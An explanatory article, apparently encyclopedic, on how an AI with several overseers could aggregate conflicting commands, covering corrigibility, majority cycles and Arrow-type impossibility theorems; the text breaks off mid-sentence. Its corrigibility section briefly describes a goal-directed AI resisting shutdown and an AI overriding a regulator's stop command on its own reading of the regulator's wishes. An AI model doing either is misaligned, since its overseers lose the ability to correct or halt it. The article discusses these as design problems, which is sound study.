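# Preference cycles and oscillation in an AI that combines commands from several overseers

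## An AI that takes commands from several overseers

Preference cycles and oscillation are two ways in which an artificial intelligence (AI) with several overseers can fail to settle on a course of action. An overseer is a person or organisation whose commands the AI should obey. Much of the literature uses the word "principal" instead, a term from economics and law for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. One overseer may order the AI to carry on while another orders it to shut down. For the AI to act at all, its designers have to give it an aggregation rule, which turns the overseers' commands or rankings into one choice. Some natural rules fail even when every overseer is consistent. The AI may oscillate, which means that it switches repeatedly among the same options with no new information to justify it. It may also stop acting, or make a choice that depends only on the order of the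 commands.

A commercial AI system ordinarily has several overseers. A developer trains the model, an operator (the company that deploys it) builds a product on it, users type requests into the product, and a regulator can intervene. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) counts the developer, the deploying company and the end user among the parties with a claim on one agent's behaviour, and treats whose interests come first as partly a governance choice that engineering alone cannot settle. Overseers within a single company can also disagree. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a chief executive who tells a shared assistant to halt the development of a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. The two have different roles, private information and aims, so their commands can conflict without a mistake or ill will on either side. The assistant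 is poorly equipped to handle this conflict because the chat interfaces tested in the study had no separate roles for separate users, and several people's commands reached the model as a single user's message with names attached.

Some AI companies have a partial solution. OpenAI assigns an authority level to every instruction its models receive and trains them to prioritize the higher-level instruction when two conflict. (OpenAI uses "developer" for what this report calls an operator, a company that builds on the model.) These levels resolve conflicts between parties at different levels, but parties at the same level need another rule, and someone has to decide which level each party gets.

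A public dispute over this broke out in June 2026. On 9 June, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic complied, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow method of getting round its safeguards was not reason enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted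 partners.

The models took no part in this, because the order went to the company, which followed it because it had to obey the law. Still, one party wanted the system to run, another wanted it restricted, and the result was a complete stop, which went further than the order Anthropic describes. The legal scholar Oren Perez treats the episode as a dispute over who should make the final decision on a model's safety. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems but does not specify who may order a suspension or what evidence they need.

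### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from its overseers. *Max Harms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's profile of one of its researchers, describes corrigibility as a disposition to stay subordinate to human operators and under their control. This is harder to build than it sounds, because a system can do more towards almost any goal while it is running than after it is switched off. According to Perez's summary of the technical literature, a sufficiently goal-directed system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown.

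Definitions vary in how much they require. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wanted an agent that also refrains from deceiving its overseers and tends to repair its safety measures when they break. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares this broad definition with a narrower one from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the pressing.

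Neither version covers two people who disagree about the button. Suppose the regulator presses it and the developer orders the system back on a minute later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, even malicious ones. This distinction is useful for excluding people who have no authority over the system, but it doesn't help when both parties are legitimate.

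A designer could make a command to stop override every other command, whoever gives it. Perez cites some formal support for this, a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of utilities can express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. A designer who wants that rule therefore has to place the stop command above all other objectives. But if several overseers can give the command, each can end the AI's work alone, for good reasons or bad. Perez's example of a stop that anyone may use is the red button beside an escalator, where a needless press can injure riders. Giving stop commands priority also doesn't resolve conflicts in which no overseer says stop.

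### Run, restrict or stop

An invented case with three overseers and three options shows most of what can go wrong. The AI can run with all its functions, run in a restricted mode, or stop. It must be in exactly one of these states at any time.

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | run | restrict | stop |
| Operator | restrict | stop | run |
| Regulator | stop | run | restrict |

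The developer wants as much of the system in use as possible. Suppose the operator would have to answer for an accident at full power. It then likes restricted mode best and would rather have no service than an unrestricted one. The regulator most wants the system stopped, but if the system is going to run, it prefers full power to restricted mode, because restricted mode switches off the logs it needs to see what the system does.

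Each of the three overseers has a transitive ranking, meaning that an overseer who puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C. No overseer is indifferent between any two options, so any vote between two options has a clear winner.

### Commands and rankings

A command picks out one option, such as "stop", while a ranking puts all the options in order. An overseer's ranking is much harder to infer from its command than the reverse, at least if it orders what it likes best. The regulator's "stop" fits the ranking in the table, but it fits the more ordinary ranking of stop over restrict over run equally well. Each of the other two commands also fits two rankings, so, leaving ties aside, the three commands could come from any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of rankings. With *n* options, one command fits (*n* − 1)! rankings, which is 24 for five options. The result of a vote between two options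 can depend on which combination the overseers actually hold.

To infer the rest of an overseer's preferences from a command, an AI must assume that the command is the overseer's sincere favourite, not a bargaining move, and that the overseer knew which options were open. It must also judge how well the overseer's commands reflect their aims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the known arguments for an AI's deference to human intervention require the AI to be suitably unsure of its own objective and to model the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals about that objective. These arguments are weaker if the human is erratic or the AI is overconfident.

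More data about the overseer would be of limited help. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), a study of AI systems that owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they serve, reviews the methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Many objectives make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone cannot identify which one a person has. If the person is also irrational, the objective is in general impossible to identify. Asking people directly also has problems, since their preference judgments shift with the framing of the question and are often not transitive.

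A deeper disagreement is whether an AI should infer its overseers' preferences at all. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the agent follows the directions it receives; under the best-interests model, it uses discretion to serve the person who gave them. Their example is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. The argument for discretion is that instructions to a complex system are never complete. *The Veto Variable* adds a result from Smitha Milli and colleagues that an AI acting on inferred preferences can serve an imperfectly rational human better than one that obeys to the letter. The argument against discretion is that it lets an AI overrule a command based on its own reading of the overseer, even though correction exists to fix mistaken readings. For example, the AI could keep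 running after a regulator says "stop" because it infers that the regulator would prefer "run".

In the example, the overseers avoid this by providing their rankings themselves. But a ranking gives only the order of the options, not how strongly the operator objects to full operation. Yang and colleagues use a measure that includes this strength. Their AI picks, from the actions that its access and authority rules allow, the action $a$ with the largest total $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$, where $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves user $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is how much that user counts. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because numerical totals can always be ordered from largest to smallest. But someone has to measure everyone's utility on a common scale and choose the weights. Yang and colleagues fix these by construction for their tests, which check whether models comply with a stated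 policy, and they leave the general problem of aggregating preferences to later work.

### Counting together, or one at a time

If an AI has the overseers' rankings but no common scale for comparing them, it can combine them by vote. In the example, counting only the commands produces a tie, because each option has one supporter. With the rankings, the AI can compare the options two at a time and see which of each pair a majority prefers. An option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician, and has an obvious claim to be the group's choice. The example has no Condorcet winner, because the three rankings produce a majority cycle (or Condorcet cycle), in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result can then depend on the agenda, which is the set of options someone puts to the vote and the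 order in which they are put.

The other procedure is sequential updating, in which the AI revises its plan as each command arrives and never counts the commands together. The simplest version is the latest-wins rule, under which a new command replaces any earlier command it contradicts. Most people would expect this from an AI with a single overseer, since people change their minds and the newer order is usually the better guide. But when three overseers give conflicting commands, the AI follows whoever spoke last. This is an example of order dependence, which means that the same commands lead to different behaviour when they arrive, or are voted on, in a different order.

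A rule that resists change also has drawbacks. It can cause lock-in, where an option stays in force only because it was there first. It can also cause deadlock, where the rule either permits no change at all or gives the AI instructions that it cannot obey together.

The two procedures can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the regulator's message arrives an hour after the operator's, the AI could treat it as a late ballot in the same vote or as a new command that replaces the old one. The message itself may not show which is right, so the overseers or the designer have to decide beforehand.

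### Whether a team can be a principal

Max Harms argues that corrigibility should be the central aim in designing advanced AI, ahead of any attempt to give the AI good values of its own. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control them. Harms lists as an open question in this work whether a team of humans can be a principal at all. He also asks what a corrigible agent should do when its principal seems to contradict itself, either because the principal is a team or because a single person is inconsistent.

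Empowering a principal means helping it get the AI to do what it wants. If, for every option, two of the three overseers prefer a different one, it is unclear what "what the team wants" refers to, and so unclear what the AI would be empowering. If the overseers are instead three separate principals and not a team, the AI must be corrigible to each of them, and it cannot obey "run" and "stop" at once.

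People often serve groups. A trustee may have several beneficiaries with conflicting interests, and trust law allows for this. Benthall and Shekman describe the duty of impartiality, which does not require a trustee to treat every beneficiary equally, only to keep self-interest and favouritism out of the balancing. The trustee example shows that an agent can be loyal to many people. It is weaker evidence that an agent can be corrigible to many, because the trustee does the balancing, and an AI that balances its overseers' wishes at its own discretion has taken over part of the decision they were supposed to control.

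A company board is perhaps the better model. Its members argue, vote by rules they accepted in advance, and send out one instruction, and the employee who receives it need not know who voted for what. A team could be a principal for an AI in the same way, provided it settles on a procedure before it starts giving orders. That answer seems right but incomplete. The AI would really be obeying the procedure, and the three overseers in the example could follow one that looks fair and still find that a majority of them wants to overturn whatever it produces.

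## How a majority cycle forms, and how often

Suppose the AI in the example decides by having its three overseers vote on each pair of options. Their rankings determine which option wins in each of the three pairs.

| Vote | Developer | Operator | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run or restrict | run | restrict | run | run wins 2–1 |
| restrict or stop | restrict | restrict | stop | restrict wins 2–1 |
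| stop or run | run | stop | stop | stop wins 2–1 |

Run beats restrict, restrict beats stop, and stop beats run, so whatever state the AI is in, two of the three overseers prefer the same other state. When it is running, the operator and the regulator want it stopped. When it is stopped, the developer and the operator want it in restricted mode. When it is in restricted mode, the developer and the regulator want it running again.

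A single person who held these three preferences would be inconsistent, but no overseer holds all three. A different pair of overseers wins each vote, and each overseer loses once. "The majority" means whichever two overseers agree about the two options being compared, rather than a fixed group with one set of opinions.

Each overseer's ranking can be treated as yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether it prefers run to restrict, restrict to stop, and stop to run. An overseer with a transitive ranking can't answer yes to all three or no to all three, because either would make its preferences circular. The developer answers yes, yes, no; the operator answers no, yes, yes; and the regulator answers yes, no, yes. Each question gets two yeses, so the majority answers yes to all three, which no consistent overseer could do. This can happen because consistency depends on how an overseer's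 answers fit together, and counting each question separately discards the information about which answers came from the same overseer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem, usually called the Condorcet paradox, in 1785. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, recount that it then fell into obscurity for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950. Arrow's theorem extends the problem well beyond majority voting. Some theorists have defended cycles as a protection for minorities against a permanent majority. That argument suits a legislature, where this year's losers can build a new coalition next year, but it is less attractive for an AI that may have seconds to decide whether to stop.

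### Counting the cases

Three options allow 3! = 6 strict rankings, so three overseers can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of them. A combination produces a cycle if the majority answers yes to all three yes-or-no questions, or no to all three. Three majority yeses require at least two yeses on each question, or six in all. No overseer can give more than two, so each must give exactly two yeses and one no, and the three noes must fall on different questions. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange that. Another six combinations produce three majority noes, which is the same cycle in the opposite direction. In total, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

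If an AI has heard "run", "restrict" and "stop" from its three overseers and knows nothing else about them, the chance of a cycle is one in four rather than 5.6%. When two overseers share a favourite, that option beats each of the others by majority vote and there is no cycle, so all 12 cycles occur when the overseers have three different favourites. As the previous section showed, three different commands leave eight possible combinations of rankings, and two of those produce a cycle.

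These percentages assume what social choice theorists call impartial culture, in which each voter's ranking is independent of the others' and every ranking is equally likely. Under this assumption, the chance of a cycle among three options rises with the number of voters, from 5.6% for three voters to 8.69% for 101, and approaches 8.77% as the group grows further.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets up the calculation of this limit, which it traces to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Write each majority answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no. A cycle means that all three answers are the same, and with an odd number of voters its probability is

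$$P = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(1 + 3E),$$

where $E$ is the average product of two of the majority answers. For a single voter, the answers to any two questions match in two of the six rankings and differ in the other four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. In a large group the vote totals follow a normal distribution with the same correlation, which gives $E = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx -0.216$. Putting this into the formula gives 8.77%.

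*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that with three candidates, the exact probability of a Condorcet winner for an odd number of voters is already close to the limit for large electorates. For an even number, a Condorcet winner is significantly less likely because votes can tie, so adding a fourth overseer to the three in the example would not clearly be an improvement.

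The number of options matters much more than the number of voters. Samuel Merrill's 1984 simulations of 25 voters under impartial culture found no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three options, 16.6% with four, 24.2% with five, 35.7% with seven and 47.5% with ten. The rate rises because a Condorcet winner has to win two head-to-head votes when there are three options and nine when there are ten. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022) analyses how the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows and the number of voters stays fixed. An AI choosing between run, restrict and stop is near the low end of Merrill's range, but one that asks its overseers to choose among ten detailed plans might not be.

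Impartial culture is a weak basis for predicting how often cycles will occur. A different assumption is that every possible tally, or count of how many voters hold each ranking, is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the chance of a cycle under this assumption as 1/16, or 6.25%, for large groups and three options. For three overseers, two of the 56 possible tallies produce a cycle, so the chance is 3.6%.

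Shared opinions can make cycles rarer or more common than they are under impartial culture, depending on what voters share. If a large group divided evenly among the three rankings in the example, each option would beat the next by about two to one, and a cycle would be practically certain. Impartial culture is therefore not a worst case, although it is often treated as one because real voters have something in common.

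*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that, under impartial culture, the paradox is also much more likely when every head-to-head vote is almost tied. With three options, the results of these votes behave like three separate coin tosses. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is again one in four.

### What prevents a cycle

Cycles disappear if everyone's preferences follow certain patterns, the best known of which is Black's single-peaked condition. The options are ordered along a line that is the same for every overseer, such as budgets from small to large. An overseer's ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of its favourite, the overseer prefers nearer options to further ones. Different overseers may have different favourites.

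When the number of overseers is odd, single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles because the median overseer's favourite beats every other option. Against any option to its right, it is preferred by the median overseer and everyone whose favourite lies further left, who together form a majority. The same holds in the other direction, so the median favourite is a Condorcet winner. The preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so the argument can be repeated until all the options are in order. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, points out the further benefit that no overseer can gain by misreporting its ranking.

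In the example, the options fall naturally on a line from stop through restrict to run, ordered by how much the system does. The developer's and operator's rankings both meet the condition. The operator's favourite is in the middle, so it may order the two ends either way. The regulator's ranking breaks the condition because its favourite is stop, yet it prefers run, at the far end of the line, to restrict, which is closer to stop. If the regulator held the more ordinary ranking of stop over restrict over run, restrict would beat each of the other options by two to one.

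No ordering of the three options along a line makes every overseer's preferences single-peaked. With three options, a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put the middle option last. The developer ranks stop last, the operator ranks run last and the regulator ranks restrict last, so whichever option is in the middle, one overseer ranks it last. This is true of any three-way cycle, but it isn't enough to cause one. All three options are ranked last by someone in 48 of the 216 combinations of rankings, and only 12 of those produce a cycle.

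A designer could require single-peaked ballots. Conitzer calls the merits of this debatable, because it forces some voters to misreport what they want. Here, it would keep the regulator from expressing its objection to the missing logs, which is what makes its ranking unusual. Conitzer also describes choosing the set of options so that single-peaked preferences become likely, which seems more promising here. If restricted mode kept its logs on, the regulator would have no stated reason to rank it last. To use this remedy, someone has to find out why an overseer's ranking is unusual, which a table of rankings doesn't show.

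Conitzer warns that when options differ along two or more dimensions, the natural extensions of the single-peaked condition no longer rule out cycles. A political candidate, for instance, may be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. The overseers in the example care about at least three things: how much of the system is in use, who answers for an accident, and whether the logs survive.

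### Cycles in real votes

Critics have long objected that the paradox hardly ever happens. Adrian van Deemen reviewed the evidence in 2014 and concluded that its practical relevance was still unsettled. The studies he covered contained 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That probably overestimates the true rate, since researchers have more reason to write about an election when they find a cycle in it.

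Later samples are much larger. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) tests a new voting method on several collections of ranked ballots and counts how many had a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella derived rankings from post-election surveys in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents rated how much they liked parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. The evidence for small groups is older and more limited. *An approach to empirical studies of voting paradoxes* (Dobra, 1983) gathers cases from committees, a classroom and an experiment.

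| Source | Votes studied | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and Volić | Australian elections | 328 | 0% |
| Todd and Volić | US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 0.4% |
| Barbaro and Kurella | national elections, from surveys | 253 | 0.4% |
| Todd and Volić | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1.3% |
| Dobra | committees and other small groups | 32 | 12.5% |
| Todd and Volić | online polls | 22,309 | 26.4% |

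Majority cycles are rare in large electorates, as the critics say. Barbaro and Kurella found none among 212 parliamentary elections and one among 41 presidential elections. That cycle, in Peru's 2011 election, disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also looked for cycles below the winner and found five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

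The two US exceptions were close. In a 2021 council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. There would have been no cycle if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes and Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, but Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

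Narrow margins don't usually lead to cycles, and one of Barbaro and Kurella's cases shows why. In their sample for the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results while leaving the third alone would have created a cycle, but that would have taken a group of extra voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents chose that order, since most people who like a left-wing party don't rank a conservative one above the centre.

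Barbaro and Kurella think this is the general explanation. Real electorates contain practically every possible ranking, so they are never strictly single-peaked, but voters rank the middle option last less often than the options on either side, which is enough to prevent a cycle.

The online polls come from a free service that anyone can use to poll a group. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the 26.4% are ties, which are common in small groups, and Todd and Volić do not separate them from cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes. The rate fell to 2.1% for polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2% for those with at least 300.

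Cycles become rarer as groups grow here, but slightly more common in the earlier calculation, because the two rest on different assumptions about voters. The earlier calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, so the voters have no common pattern. When a population does have one, a large group reflects it, while a small group may miss it by chance. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared twelve models of voters with real ranked ballots. The model that matched best represents voters and candidates as points in a space, and voters prefer candidates near them. In that model, the chance of a cycle is 5% for 100 voters, 0.5% for 1,000 and 0.06% for 10,000.

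### Whether overseers resemble voters

Three overseers are more like a committee than an electorate, so Dobra's cases are more relevant. But there are only 32 votes, of which 18 came from a single experiment and six from a single class, so the 12.5% is only a rough guide. Only one of the four votes without a Condorcet winner was a complete cycle; the other three contained a tie.

One of the ties arose when an economics department had to decide whether to hire candidate A, candidate B or both. Hiring both beat B by 9 to 5, B beat A by 8 to 6, and hiring both tied with A. One voter could have completed a cycle by swapping their second and third choices. The chairman, who had no vote, chose B. The complete cycle occurred when ten members of another economics department ranked candidates for its personnel committee. They filled the seats using a different voting rule, and nobody noticed the cycle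 until after the meeting.

Dobra concludes from such cases that the lack of a Condorcet winner need not cause instability, because committees run out of time, chairmen decide, and trying to reverse a decision takes effort. This is a good reason to think that cycles need not paralyse human groups, but it is less reassuring for an AI that mechanically compares its overseers' rankings. Such a system has no chairman or time limit unless its designers add them, and asking for another vote may take an overseer almost no effort.

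The other doubt comes from Conitzer's warning, which suggests that overseers who care about different things will produce cycles more often than voters on a left-right scale. Barbaro and Kurella's data count somewhat against this. In their statistical analysis, describing voters' ratings took two underlying dimensions in 34% of the elections and three in another 49%, yet there were almost no cycles. Judging on several criteria can therefore produce cycles but doesn't make them likely, at least when there are many voters and their opinions on one dimension largely predict their rankings.

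Condorcet winners are less common in some other kinds of rankings. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a broad collection of elections, counting sports results and city rankings as well as ordinary votes. Overall, 86% had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the city rankings did. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one other and lost to none. About a third had neither.

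Dobra records no cycle, however, in the most relevant case, which is about as close as these cases come to overseers with separate responsibilities. In 1973, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 pairs of flight paths for the two spacecraft later called Voyager, each according to how useful the paths were to its own research. Still, of four methods for combining the rankings, two favoured one pair of paths and two favoured another. The engineers modified one of the pairs and persuaded the teams to accept it.

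None of this gives a rate for AI overseers, and the election figures of around 1% are probably a poor substitute. They average over many contests, including ones where nearly everyone agrees, whereas an aggregation rule matters most when the overseers have already issued different commands. Overseers also disagree for different reasons than voters do. The Minneapolis cycle depended on 15 votes and might not have recurred in a second ballot. The cycle in the example would return every time the same three options came up, because the operator's liability and the regulator's need for logs come with their jobs.

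## What Arrow's theorem rules out, and what weaker guarantees cost

Majority voting gives no consistent ranking for the three overseers in the example. Switching to a different aggregation rule may not solve the problem, because in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five of a set of conditions that each look modest. His theorem covers every rule that turns the overseers' rankings into a single ranking for the AI, including rules that involve no voting. The table follows the version of the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with overseers in place of citizens.

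| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any rankings | The rule gives a result for every combination of transitive rankings the overseers could hold | Majority voting by an odd number of overseers, if the designer admits only single-peaked rankings |
| Transitive result | The result ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle | Majority voting |
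| Unanimity | If every overseer prefers A to B, the result puts A above B | A ranking that the designer fixed in advance |
| Independence | The result for A and B depends only on how each overseer ranks A against B | Points for each place in a ranking |
| No dictator | No overseer always gets A above B just by preferring A to B, for every A and B | Copying the developer's ranking |

By Arrow's theorem, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator when there are three or more options, so no rule meets all five. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote meets them all.

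Independence is the least obvious of the five. It excludes the Borda count, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes as the most widely used rule that awards points by rank. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, the three options in the example tie at three points each. Now suppose the operator changes its ranking to stop first, restrict second and run last. Restrict falls to two points while run keeps three, so run now ranks above restrict, although no overseer has changed how it ranks those two options against each other.

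One argument for independence is that overseers can easily manipulate the result without it, for example by ranking a strong rival last. Arrow also argued that a society can observe people's preferences only among the options it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie replied that the condition also excludes opinions about options that are on the ballot, which are observable and, in the ordinary sense, relevant.

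Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, raise the stronger objection that the same vote between two options can justify preferring one of them in one context but not in another. If the operator ranked restrict first, run second and stop last, run would beat both other options by two to one, and its win over restrict would seem a fair reason to prefer it. In the original example, the vote between run and restrict is the same but belongs to a cycle. A rule that meets independence has to treat the two cases alike. This seems a good reason to doubt independence, though giving it up brings back the problem of manipulation.

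The condition that the rule must handle any rankings suits a designer who has to write the rule before knowing what the overseers want. It is stronger than necessary if the designer knows that some rankings will never come up. But excluding a few rankings is not always enough to escape the theorem, because a typical proof works whenever there are three options that the overseers could rank in any way.

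### Why one overseer ends up in control

To keep the proof short, we assume that no overseer ranks two options as equal. A group of overseers can force A over B if the result puts A above B whenever every member prefers A to B, whatever the other overseers prefer. By the unanimity condition, all the overseers together can force any option over any other. The proof shows that a group able to force one option over another can force any option over any other, and that any such group with two or more members contains a smaller group with the same power.

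Start with a group that gets A over B in the hardest case, where all its members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Let C be a third option, and take any combination of rankings in which every member of the group prefers A to C. The other overseers may rank A and C however they like. By independence, the result for A and C stays the same if the overseers move B around in their rankings. So let the members place B between A and C, and let everyone else place B above both. The result now has these properties:

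1. A is above B, because this is the hardest case, which the group wins.
2. B is above C, because every overseer prefers B to C.
3. A is therefore above C, because the result is transitive.

The group can thus force A over C. A similar argument, which moves A instead, shows that it can also force C over B. Whenever the members prefer C to B, we can place A between the two in the members' rankings and below both in everyone else's. Unanimity then puts C above A, and the hardest case puts A above B, so C is above B. Repeating the two arguments with the new pairs shows that the group can force every remaining pair, including B over A. If there are more than three options, the same steps extend to the others.

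The next step shrinks the group that can force every choice. Suppose the developer and the operator can do so together, and all three overseers hold the rankings in the example. The developer and the operator both prefer restrict to stop, so the combined ranking puts restrict above stop. If it also puts run above stop, the developer has won that pair against both other overseers, which is the hardest case, so the developer can force every choice alone. Otherwise, stop ranks at least level with run, so restrict ranks above run. Only the operator prefers restrict to run, so the operator can force every choice alone.

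Any group that can force every choice can be shrunk in the same way, whatever its size. We split the group in two and give one part the developer's ranking, the other part the operator's, and all the overseers outside the group the regulator's. One of the two parts can then force every choice. Since the number of overseers is finite, repeated splitting ends with one overseer who can force every choice, a dictator. The three rankings used here are the ones that produce the majority cycle. A rule that must turn them into a transitive ranking has to give one overseer its way against the other two on some choice, and independence then extends that overseer's power to every other choice.

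Holliday and Pacuit point out that if no overseer ranks two options as equal, the combined ranking is an exact copy of the dictator's. They also describe a rule under which the dictator changes with the membership. It numbers the voters and copies the ranking of the highest-numbered voter taking part. An AI that obeys the most senior overseer currently connected would work like this. One overseer would decide everything until the set of connected overseers changed, when a different one might take over.

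In Arrow's theorem, a "dictator" is someone who is always on the winning side, whether or not that person has any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee member who always adopts the opinion of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he meets the definition without controlling anything. He no longer meets it if the overseers can hold any combination of rankings, because a dictator must then prevail even when everyone else disagrees.

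### Requiring only strict preference to be transitive

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a group's preferences to be as orderly as a person's. Arrow replied, in the 1963 edition of his book, that a transitive ranking makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. This is a good reason to want a transitive ranking in an AI, because without one its behaviour could depend on which options its overseers happened to compare first.

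Charles Plott showed in 1973, however, that path independence does not require full transitivity. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C. Ties need not be transitive, so A may tie with B and B with C even though A ranks above C, just as a person may be unable to tell neighbouring shades of grey apart but can easily tell the first shade in a series from the last.

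Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker demand and all of Arrow's other conditions. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) calls it the Pareto extension rule. If no overseer is indifferent between two options, the rule ranks one above the other only when every overseer prefers it, and otherwise ties them. Every overseer therefore has a veto, though none is a dictator. In the example, the three overseers don't all agree on how to rank any two options, so all the options tie and the AI learns nothing about what to do.

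Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and its strict preferences are transitive, there is an oligarchy, a group of overseers who can force any choice when they agree. When they disagree, each member can block a choice, meaning that the result never puts B above A if that member prefers A to B.

Much of Arrow's proof carries over. A group able to force one choice can still force all of them, because that step only ever combines two strict preferences. The shrinking step fails because it relies on a tie, and a weaker one takes its place: if two groups can each force every choice, so can the overseers who belong to both. To see why, give the overseers these rankings:

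| Overseers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In both groups | A, B, C |
| Only in the first group | C, A, B |
| Only in the second group | B, C, A |
| In neither group | C, A, B |

Everyone in the first group prefers A to B, and everyone in the second prefers B to C, so the result ranks A above C. Only the overseers in both groups prefer A to C, and they have won against everyone else. (The two groups must share a member, or A would rank above C against everyone's wishes.) The overlap of all the groups that can force every choice is therefore also such a group, and it is the oligarchy. Each of its members has a veto. If the result ranked B above A against a member's wishes, the overseers who preferred B to A could force every choice without that member. This is impossible, because every group that can force every choice includes the whole oligarchy.

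When the oligarchs disagree about two options, each blocks the other and the options tie. Overseers outside the oligarchy therefore have no influence, as long as no overseer ranks options as equal. In the example, if the developer and the operator form the oligarchy, then restrict ranks above stop and run ties with both, regardless of the regulator's ranking. A larger oligarchy takes more overseers into account but leaves more ties, while an oligarchy of one leaves none and is a dictatorship.

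### Banning only cycles

An even weaker requirement is that the result contain no cycle. It allows A to rank above B and B above C while A only ties with C. Having no cycle guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten, which may be all that an AI needs. Rules that meet this requirement need not have an oligarchy, but several theorems show that some overseer must hold a veto if the rule also meets certain other conditions.

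A 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb fits the example. As Holliday and Pacuit state it, the theorem applies when there are at least as many options as overseers and the rule meets independence, neutrality (it treats all options alike) and monotonicity (an option never loses ground by gaining support). If such a rule handles any rankings and never produces a cycle, some overseer has a veto over every pair of options. Bossert and colleagues note that the theorem does not need the unanimity condition.

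Take three overseers and three options, and suppose nobody has a veto. Then for each overseer, there is some case where the result goes against that overseer's preference on some pair of options. By monotonicity, the result still goes against that preference when both of the other overseers oppose it, and by neutrality, the same is true for every pair. So any two overseers can outvote the third on any pair. This is majority voting, which produces a cycle with the rankings in the example.

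Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *General possibility theorems for group decisions*, without requiring neutrality. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) summarises the 1972 paper's conditions as no cycles for any combination of rankings, unanimity, independence, and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if even one overseer shifts towards A and nobody shifts away, a tie between A and B must break in A's favour, and A must stay ahead if it already led.

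That theorem also requires at least four overseers. The following rule for three overseers meets all its other conditions and gives nobody a veto over every pair:

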